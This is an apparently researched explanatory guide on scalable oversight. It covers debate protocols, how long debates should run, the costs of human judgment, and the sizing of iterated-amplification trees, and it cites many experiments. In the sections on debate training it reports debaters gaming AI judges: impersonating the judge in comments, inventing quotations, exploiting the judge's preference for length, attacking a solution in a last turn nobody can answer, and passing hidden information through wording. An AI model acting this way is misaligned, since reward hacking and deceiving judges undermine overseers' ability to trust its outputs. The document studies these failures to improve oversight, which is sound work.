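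The paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether debate could still verify some computations if the human were wrong on an arbitrary but limited set of questions, or on a randomly chosen set. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for stronger protocols that would partly reduce this problem. It starts from a large tree of questions with human judgments at the bottom, where an unknown fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. Irving hopes a protocol can handle some classes of error that would otherwise have to be fixed in the tree.

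Stable arguments offer some protection against a judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, a claim rests on 66 good papers out of 99. If people would wrongly reject six of the 66, Alice can concede those six and defend the other 60, which is still a majority. But 11 errors would then be enough to overturn her answer, instead of 17, so ρ rises from about 4 to 5.5. If the same happens at each of three levels, the random-subclaim protocol needs more than twice as many runs. If people would wrongly reject 17 of the papers, Alice can't win with the true answer.

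The direction of the errors also matters. If people wrongly accept papers, a false claim can gain a majority, and more runs won't expose it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate and recursive reward modelling both lack a good way to combine correlated evidence, and may therefore fail on alignment research that people find hard to judge.

### From queries to hours

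Zhang and colleagues caution that the number of checks does not show how long a human review takes. Neither they nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues timed anyone, so converting checks into hours requires assuming a time per judgment. The table uses two assumed times: one minute, which might be enough to compare two timetable entries, and two hours, the time assumed earlier for one claim in a research report.

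| What the judge has to settle | Human judgments | At one minute each | At two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disputed step, exact judgments | 1 | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| A schedule with 100 requirements, *c* = 90% | 332 | 5.5 hours | 664 hours |
| One noisy dispute, K = 1, *d* = 10, Hoeffding | about 15,000 | 250 hours | 29,000 hours |
| One noisy dispute, K = 1, *d* = 150, Hoeffding | 3.3 million | 55,000 hours | 6.6 million hours |
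| One noisy dispute, K = 1, constants as printed | 19.9 million | 332,000 hours | 40 million hours |

At a minute per judgment and 2,000 working hours a year, the last row would take 166 years of work. The theorem also requires independent answers to the same question. A person asked twice will mostly repeat their first answer, so the answers would have to come from something like 20 million different people, and few questions about research methods have that many qualified raters.

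A developer could instead define the right answer by a fixed panel, such as 50 named specialists who each give one answer. Asking all 50 would give the panel's share exactly and take 100 hours, at two hours each. This moves the difficulty to the debaters. Each vote is worth two percentage points and the tolerance is a sixth of a point, so an honest Alice would have to predict the exact number of votes.

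Training multiplies all of these figures by the number of disputes. If 10,000 training debates each end in one exact judgment, the judgments take 167 hours in total at one minute each and 20,000 hours at two hours each, although both cases count as O(1) queries per debate.

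## Choose the number of rounds and words in a debate

A developer also has to decide how long the debaters may argue, because the judge reads their arguments before ruling. A judge who reads 240 words a minute takes just under four minutes to read a 900-word transcript, so reading 10,000 training debates would take about 625 hours. If each debate consisted of one 150-word critique, reading them would take 104 hours, plus the time to read the answers under dispute. By the theorem on rounds, more rounds let debaters settle harder problems, which is a reason to allow long debates. But in experiments with real debaters and judges, most of the benefit has come from the first critique.

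In some experiments, researchers take the models as they are, each debate is judged once, and they measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. In others, they train the model using the verdict as a reward and measure whether its own answers improve. The best debate length may differ between the two, because debaters learn in training to exploit whatever length they are given.

### Pixels, quotations and 900 words

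The paper that proposed debate included a small experiment in which the budget was a number of pixels. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each claimed a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had four or six. The judge recognised 48.2% of digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. If the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The two extra pixels helped most when the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so they played much closer to optimally than language models do in a written argument.

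In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried early written debates of one and two turns about long reading passages. Neither length significantly improved people's accuracy, according to the history in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with human debaters. Julian Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that only the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and they could show the judge certified quotations from it. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debates between people took significantly fewer rounds than any of the other settings. The researchers also measured how much information the judge gained per round, in bits. A judge who goes from 50% to 90% confidence in the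 right answer has gained about 0.85 bits, or 0.28 per round if that took three rounds. But the researchers did not assign the lengths at random, so some debates may have been short because their questions were easy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed the length of debates in advance. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech, so the judge read up to 900 words about a story of roughly 5,000. A consultant got 300 words per speech, which kept the total the same. Khan and colleagues set strict word limits partly because the model judges favoured longer arguments. People judged 88% of debates correctly, compared with 78% of consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Model judges were correct 76%, 54% and 48% of the time,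 respectively.

They also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a separate model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a consultant, who argues without an opponent.

In all these story experiments, debaters could use each speech to show the judge evidence it could not otherwise see. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton removed this advantage on many tasks by giving the judge the same information as the debaters. The results were more mixed, and debate's lead over consultancy was smaller.

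### When one critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the clearest test of rebuttals. A strong model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer and explains why. Both then give two more speeches, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem and answer judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer and there is no critic.

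Elasky and colleagues score the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers. One of their consultancy judges accepted every answer and was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five debater-judge pairings. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening, the judges in those three pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and their scores did not measurably change.

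In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added maths problems. The table gives macro-F1 for the eight combinations of task and judge.

| Task and judge | Answer alone | Answer and one critique | Full debate | Full consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.766 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.535 |
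| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.682 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.541 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.777 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.741 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in four, and the average change was less than half a point. On maths, a consultant's one-sided defence of its answer lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points compared with showing the answer alone. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy on maths by 6 points, but the judge did just as well when shown only the answer.

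The puzzle results can't rule out a modest effect of rebuttals, because they cover only 120 puzzles. If two versions of a debate lead to the same verdict on 94% of the puzzles, the verdicts differ on about seven. The difference would be statistically significant only if all seven favoured the same version, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The code tests are more informative because they used nearly 1,000 problems.

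A critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B judged code, it did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the criticism instead, and more speeches give such a judge more to summarise.

The critic in these experiments could agree with the answer. In the comments on the update, Michael objected that this was a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate. We can therefore conclude less about rebuttals from the result, since an answer needs less defence when its critic has no reason to attack it unfairly.

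Other tasks show a similar drop in returns after the first round. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varied the number of rounds from zero to five while models judged attempts to break another model's safety rules. Agreement with the correct labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.571 without debate to 0.696 after one round and 0.733 after three. It then fell to 0.722 after five, though a drop this small could be noise. The first round provided about three quarters of the gain from three rounds. One round cost 2.3 times as much as no debate, and three rounds cost 3.3 times as much.

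*MADRAG* (2026) reports a much steeper decline when debate is used to score essays, with an advocate praising the essay and a sceptic replying. A second exchange sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. *MADRAG* suggests this happened because longer debates became wordy, drifted off the point and contradicted themselves.

### People and models reading the same 600 words

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose a debate length that would hold people's attention. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, gave three speeches of at most 100 words. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

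People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since one of the weaker models did correct its judgments. The comparison with people is also uneven, because several of the models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false belief, which brought their accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, but Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing. Carro and colleagues never varied the length, so we don't know whether people would have done as well with 200 words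 instead of 600.

### What changes when debaters train to win

An early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first success, using the same kind of questions as Khan and colleagues, about a story hidden from the judge. Debaters in both studies had to defend assigned answers.

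In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could improve the answers themselves. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who critiques it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct, voting eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

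They compared this with two other training methods. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without any critique, and Alice's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6%. In the other, the reward came from the correct answers, and accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Debate reached 74.7%, so it closed 45% of the gap between them. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone.

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the statistical test behind it is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The change in accuracy after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With Bob,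 her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers to compare with can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

Debate needed more training to reach that point. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch was used to train Alice's solutions.

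### From 50 words to no limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques, and his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to this kind of judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players.

They then limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Alice's solution had no limit. The three settings led to similar peaks, and the 74.7% figure pools them with a fourth run that used a different prompt. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, although Alice's accuracy didn't fall. Tripling the limit mattered little within this range, but the experiment doesn't show where between 150 words and no limit the training starts to fail.

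A tight word limit can also prevent a good critic from explaining an error. A critic can point out a transcription mistake in 50 words, but may need more to explain a subtle error in a proof and the steps around it. Kenton and colleagues recognise this problem and expect that progress will require stronger judges or rules that allow longer explanations without inviting abuse.

### Who gets the last word

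Kenton and colleagues also let Alice answer Bob's critique. With the normal judge, this extra turn did not help in preliminary runs, because one critique already kept the judge accurate. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, the rebuttal helped, and Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

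The transcripts suggest why. Against the weakened judge, Bob learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own shows the risk of giving the critic the extra turn. It used school competition maths, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the weaker judge, and compared a single critique with a four-turn debate in which the critic also spoke last. Solutions became more accurate in both. But in the four-turn version the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and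 then argue against it in its last, when nobody could reply.

That judge may have done worse for other reasons. Each speech could run to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words, almost four times the length of the longest critique Kenton and colleagues allowed. The debaters could already solve most of the problems, and the results come from a single random seed. The results still show that one extra turn can help or hurt depending on who gets it.

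### Adding one turn at a time

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated debate training in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers calculated which solution would win if each player could pick its best moves from a random sample. Picking moves this way imitates training because both favour whatever the judge rewards, but it can't teach a model new strategies.

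On programming problems, choosing solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy when there was no critique. With a critique, it raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on logic puzzles. To check whether debate did better only because it used more text, the researchers gave the solver an equally large thinking budget. Debate still did better on both tasks. On proofs in Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and the extra thinking helped more than debate. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

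Each question takes roughly 52,500 model calls, which cost about $500, and 50,000 of those calls are for rebuttals. Without rebuttals, the same sampling would need about 2,550 calls. The number of calls multiplies with every turn in this method, whereas an ordinary training run plays out one continuation of most debates.

A short critique may convince a judge without proving much, as one published example shows. A program is supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, its formula gives 6. A critic says the correct value is 4, and the judge becomes certain that the program is wrong. The judge is right about the program, but the correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step from the centre to a neighbour, one step back, and then an average of three more to reach the other neighbour.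 A rebuttal could truthfully point out the critic's mistake, which might persuade the judge to accept the faulty program.

Arcadia Alignment and Kenton and colleagues disagree about whether the critic needs training. In the Arcadia experiments, a critic that only followed its instructions was about as useful as one whose critiques the researchers had selected for winning. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. The difference may come from how strongly the solver is optimized. Picking the best of 20 solutions gives the solver few chances to exploit a fixed critic, while a long training run gives it thousands. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit the weaker one.

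### Whether the results conflict

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, while Kenton and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment each found cases where rebuttals helped. The critics had different incentives. Elasky's critic could say that an answer was correct. Arcadia instructed its critic never to concede, and Kenton's critic got no reward for conceding, so both attacked correct answers as well as incorrect ones. A rebuttal is most useful when the judge can't tell alone that an attack is unfair. This would explain why rebuttals helped the weakened judge but not the normal one, though no experiment has varied the critic's incentives while keeping everything else the same.

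Another round of debate may expose a flaw the judge has missed, but it also gives a debater another chance to talk the judge out of a correct verdict. Suppose the judge initially accepts every answer, and each round exposes 40% of the remaining flaws but also persuades the judge to reject 5% of the sound answers it still accepts. These rates are invented, but they show how the best number of rounds depends on the questions.

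| Rounds | Flawed answers accepted | Sound answers rejected | Errors if half the answers are flawed | Errors if a tenth are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 14% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| 6 | 5% | 26% | 16% | 24% |

If half the answers are flawed, five rounds are best. If a tenth are flawed, even one round causes slightly more errors than it prevents, although it may still be worthwhile if accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one. If half are flawed but a better critic exposes 80% of the flaws per round, two rounds are best. Training can change both rates, so the best number of rounds may change too.

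Extra rounds can do harm even if the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves that a debater can use its choice of wording to pass the judge information unrelated to the question, and that the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### How far this is from recursive debate

None of these experiments tests the long debates that the theory describes. Bisecting a procedure of a million steps takes 20 rounds, but the experiments that fixed a number of rounds used at most five, and their debates didn't narrow down to a single step. The judge usually read a complete answer and then more and more comments about it. A second speech that repeats the same dispute is very different from one that moves the debate to a smaller claim, so the finding that rebuttals add little is almost no evidence about whether recursion works.

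In the maths experiments, the judge also has to do work that recursion is supposed to remove. Kenton and colleagues have the judge decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. If Bob exposes a bad step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right anyway, which may mean solving the problem.

The human debates of 2020 did recurse, and they ran into obfuscated arguments. More recently, in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to use prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They describe this as the first full test of the protocol. Although they carefully aligned the rewards with the theory's assumptions, they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

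### Setting and monitoring a length

When the judge gives a single verdict on an answer they can read in full, a sensible starting point is to show them the answer plus one critique. The developer should compare this setup with the answer alone as well as with consultancy, because a misleading consultant can make any debate look good. The comparison requires some questions with known answers, and on those the critic should be clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. If it isn't, the developer should find a better critic before adding more rounds.

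A rebuttal is worth testing if the judge often rejects sound answers after reading a critique. For training, only the range of 50 to 150 words per critique has good evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from maths problems and one pair of models. Small differences between settings are hard to measure. A developer would need about 7,000 problems for each setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 74.7% from 72.6% accuracy on separate sets of problems.

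During training, the developer should keep testing on questions that have known answers and never affect the reward. The following signs suggest that the length or the order of turns is wrong.

| Sign | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bob wins almost every debate and his critiques keep growing | The judge favours length or emphasis | A lower word limit |
| The judge rejects more sound answers after Bob's final speech | Nobody can answer his last accusation | Give Alice the last turn |
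| Alice's reward rises while her accuracy falls | She has learned to exploit the judge | Add a critique, or a stronger critic |
| The judge follows the critic even when the critic is wrong | It summarises instead of checking | A better judge, before any extra turns |
| Bob's private reasoning contains real flaws that his critique leaves out | The word limit is too tight | A higher limit |

Agreement among several judges is a poor signal that a debate has run long enough. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of model judges discussed their verdicts. In a panel of six, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 55% to 95% after one round and 99% after three. Accuracy barely changed in the full panel of seven, and every wrong decision became unanimous. Most of the first-round increase also appeared when judges reconsidered without seeing each other's views.

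Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion among people either. Participants who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. When groups voted without discussion, their accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. A developer with several judges should therefore collect their verdicts separately and use extra time for more debates.

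## Size the question tree in iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, every subquestion needs an answer, whereas debaters follow only one disputed branch of an argument. The top-level answer therefore depends on thousands of short pieces of work. The time and compute needed depend on how many pieces there are and how long each one takes, and the answer's reliability depends on how often a piece goes wrong and whether anybody notices.

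### A person with copies to consult

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with help from a model M. Distillation trains M to imitate Amp(M). At first the model is useless and the human can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned those answers, the human can also answer questions that split into simple ones, and the model learns those next.

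This training tries to approach HCH, a tree of people. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines HCH more exactly by imagining Hugh, who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Some idealized-reflection schemes also use HCH to define what a person values.

A commenter objected that this definition probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh just repeats whatever the machine tells him, any answer fits the definition. Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom have no machine and must answer alone.

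The question tree has four budgets: the minutes each person gets, the number of subquestions each person may ask (the width), the depth, and the number of distillation rounds. Each round adds one level, so a developer who wants six levels below the top trains six models. The first imitates a person working alone, the second imitates a person helped by the first model, and so on. A person helped by the sixth model then sits at the top of the tree.

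Christiano and colleagues point out that the team does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But the model must also keep some of that gain when it imitates the team. If the team improves the answers by 10% and imitation then loses 5% of their quality, the answers get 4.5% better each round. If imitation loses 10%, they get 1% worse each round.

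### Five toy tasks in 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic problems. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must work out an item's position after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find its position after 32 applications, the decomposer asks where it is after 16, then asks where another 16 would take it from there. Splitting every question down to single applications would take 32 look-ups. In training, the decomposer makes only the first split, and the current model answers both questions from what it has already learned.

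The loop learned all five tasks. It took somewhat more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the computation per question, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each level because each answer requires several correct answers from the level below.

The decomposer was a hand-written program, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real problems. At 15 minutes per call, a person in its place would have needed roughly 1,500 to 6,000 hours, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to take many more calls. They reduced the number of calls to the decomposer by training a second model to predict what it would do.

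### Nineteen thousand people for 15 minutes each

Suppose each person has 15 minutes and asks five subquestions, and the tree has six levels below the top. It then contains 1 + 5 + 25 + ... + 15,625 = 19,531 people, who work for about 4,900 hours in total. If everyone on a level can work at the same time, the answer arrives in under two hours. If each subquestion depends on the answer to the one before, the final answer takes the full 4,900 hours.

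| Minutes per person | Width | Levels below the top | People | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 781 | 195 |
| 15 | 5 | 6 | 19,531 | 4,900 |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | 19,531 | 9,800 |
| 15 | 6 | 6 | 55,987 | 14,000 |
| 15 | 5 | 7 | 97,656 | 24,400 |
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 1,111,111 | 278,000 |

Doubling everyone's time adds less total working time than letting each person ask one more question. If longer sessions allow a shallower tree, they can easily save more time than they add.

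Suppose each person makes one mistake per thousand answers, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that all 19,531 people answer correctly is 0.999^19,531, or about three in a billion. For a 90% chance of success, each person could make only about one mistake per 185,000 answers. A distilled model makes this harder because it adds its own copying errors to the person's.

GPT-3, an early language model, showed the same decline on a small scale when EleutherAI, a research group, had it work out nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problem into steps still helped, since GPT-3 got only 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly.

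The three-in-a-billion figure is for the least stable kind of decomposition. At the other extreme, if each answer rests on five independent lines of evidence and stays correct even when any two are wrong, the same error rate per person makes the top answer wrong only about 0.1% of the time, however deep the tree goes. Few questions offer five independent lines of evidence at every level, but partial redundancy helps too. In the 2018 experiments, the decomposer for shortest paths obtained two candidate routes, kept the better one, and returned a question mark if the subanswers were inconsistent.

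### What voting recovers

A developer can also put several people on each question. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, collect answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each voter is independently right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

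1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table applies this to the tree of 19,531 questions, using the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of getting every one right.

| Each person is right | Lead required | Chance that every answer is right | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 2 | 98% | 9,800 |
| 99% | 3 | 98% | 15,000 |
| 90% | 6 | 96% | 37,000 |
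| 60% | 32 | 96% | 780,000 |

In the first row, doubling the hours raises the chance of success from three in a billion to 98%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a much larger tree needs only a few more votes per question.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. It made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

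The calculation assumes that all voters on a question work from the same subquestions. In Hanoi the prompt fixes the steps, but people may split an open question differently. If two people answer every question and each asks five subquestions of their own, the tree grows to 2.2 million people and 556,000 hours. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a split before starting, and they could choose a bad one.

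Extra voters cannot remove mistakes that all the voters share. This is a particular problem for HCH, where every voter is a copy of the same person. If that person's misconceptions affect one question in 10,000, the tree has only a 14% chance of avoiding them all, no matter how many copies vote. For a 95% chance, the misconceptions could affect no more than one question in about 380,000.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports shared mistakes of this kind in a far shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player swaps two blocks of pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes 168 moves with 12 pieces in each block. The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. With voting, it solved the puzzle in 16% of runs. More votes would not have helped. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right move, requiring a lead of three votes selects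 that move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 2% of the time.

Giving each call a little more context raised success to 56%. When votes on a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before, and tallied the plans' choices at the disputed move. A model that has to continue from a bad move may run into a contradiction and correct itself. They also found that different models got stuck on largely different moves, so a mixed group of models should share fewer errors. The same reasoning favours a varied group of people over copies of one person.

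### Whether 15 minutes is long enough

Short sessions are attractive because they produce more training data. In 4,900 hours, people can provide 19,531 examples of 15 minutes' work but only about two examples of a year's study. A developer who could train a model to imitate a year of careful thought might not need the question tree.

The main objection is that some understanding takes long, uninterrupted study. A student who has spent months with a textbook may be able to solve its hardest exercise. It is much less clear that people who have never opened the book could solve it in any number of 15-minute sessions. The student draws on a feel for the subject that may be hard to divide into messages.

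Christiano replies by appealing to universality. He argues that above some threshold of basic ability, people who can follow instructions and delegate questions can together carry out reasoning that none of them could do alone. No participant has to understand the whole subject, just as no single step of a computer program contains the whole computation.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a result of this kind for language models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Their model can call itself to solve a subproblem in a fresh context, and only the answer returns to the original context. For a computation of T steps, each context needs room for the question plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. For a trillion steps, log₂ T is about 40.

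Reducing the context this way can take an enormous amount of time. The chain of calls may be about as long as the computation itself, and the model may repeat calls unless it stores the results. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of a trillion calls in turn, the answer would take nearly 30 million years. The theorem doesn't resolve the textbook objection either. As Yang and colleagues note, recursion cannot make a context shorter than the text required for a single call. If understanding a subquestion requires reading the whole book, the person answering it still has to read it all.

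John Wentworth made a broader case against problem factorization in 2022. He accepts that many problems split well, as in production lines and competitive markets. But a general method has to split every subproblem, and a single one that people can't split may spoil the result. A group can do whatever an individual can by letting one member do all the work, so that ability doesn't support factorization. The group has to succeed without anyone doing a large share.

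In the example tree, 3,906 people have to split a question. If one question in a thousand can't be split, only about 2% of such trees will contain none of these questions, and voting won't help because everyone gets stuck on the same ones. A more flexible budget might help, since the tree would contain about four such questions on average, and giving each one to a person for a 160-hour month would add only 13% to the total hours. But the developer would need to recognise these questions, and the model would have to learn from examples of month-long study, which short sessions were meant to avoid.

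William Saunders, one of the researchers behind Ought's experiments described below, has argued that HCH differs from strangers doing online piecework because people in the tree could train together beforehand and agree on strategies for dividing questions. Other defenders expect to need trees far larger than those in any experiment with people, along with software that reuses earlier answers. On this view, amplification might work even if no small group ever solves a hard textbook exercise in short sessions. Failed experiments with people are then weak evidence against the method, but its supporters have no successful experiment to cite.

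### Ten minutes of code and 600 characters of evidence

Ought, a research organisation, tested both kinds of limit on people. It built an app called Relay, in which each participant works on a problem for ten minutes and then hands over their notes and code to someone new (Ought, 2018). About a hundred programmers volunteered to try mathematical programming problems that would take one programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of work they started 40 problems and solved four.

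That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, so individuals given the same total time would probably have solved more. Ought did not run that comparison, and the participants had little practice at working this way. The longest chain had 41 people, who worked for almost seven hours in total and left a one-line bug in the program. One participant remembered spending entire ten-minute turns reading the earlier notes. Work went better when an earlier participant had left a small, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

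Relay passes unfinished work along a chain instead of passing questions down a tree, as HCH does. Yang and colleagues show that recursion can do everything that passing on a summary can and, under standard assumptions, more. The failure of most relays is therefore stronger evidence against handing over unfinished work than against splitting questions.

In experiments that did use trees, Ought lacked the resources to have time-limited participants answer every subquestion. It gave other participants, called oracles, unlimited time and full background information, and had them answer the subquestions that would give the least evidence about whether splitting questions works.

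*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) limited how much each judge could read instead of how long they could think. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, either directly or through subclaims, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, with at most 400 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal. The procedure rejected a claim if the judges' combined rating of any step was too low.

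Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought then chose the voting settings that kept false acceptances rare.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The extra level made no clear difference. These results are optimistic, because the researchers picked the settings after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy in the second row fell as low as 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings.

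A short context can leave out evidence that is scattered through a text, as happened in one mistaken judgment. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Remarks throughout the review made this clear, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, but it was hard to convey in a 200-character quotation. A 5,000-character review takes about three and a half minutes to read, so in this case giving one judge a few more minutes would probably have been better than adding another level to the tree.

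### Language models that divide their own work

Language models can now build such trees themselves. In one design, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies, the model reads only the current subproblem and returns only its answer, much as a person in HCH does.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text and can send passages to further model calls. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tasks. One requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list, and the other requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

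| Levels of calls allowed | Entries, GPT-5 | Entries, Qwen3-Coder | Pairs, GPT-5 | Pairs, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no code | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 (code only) | 36.0 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
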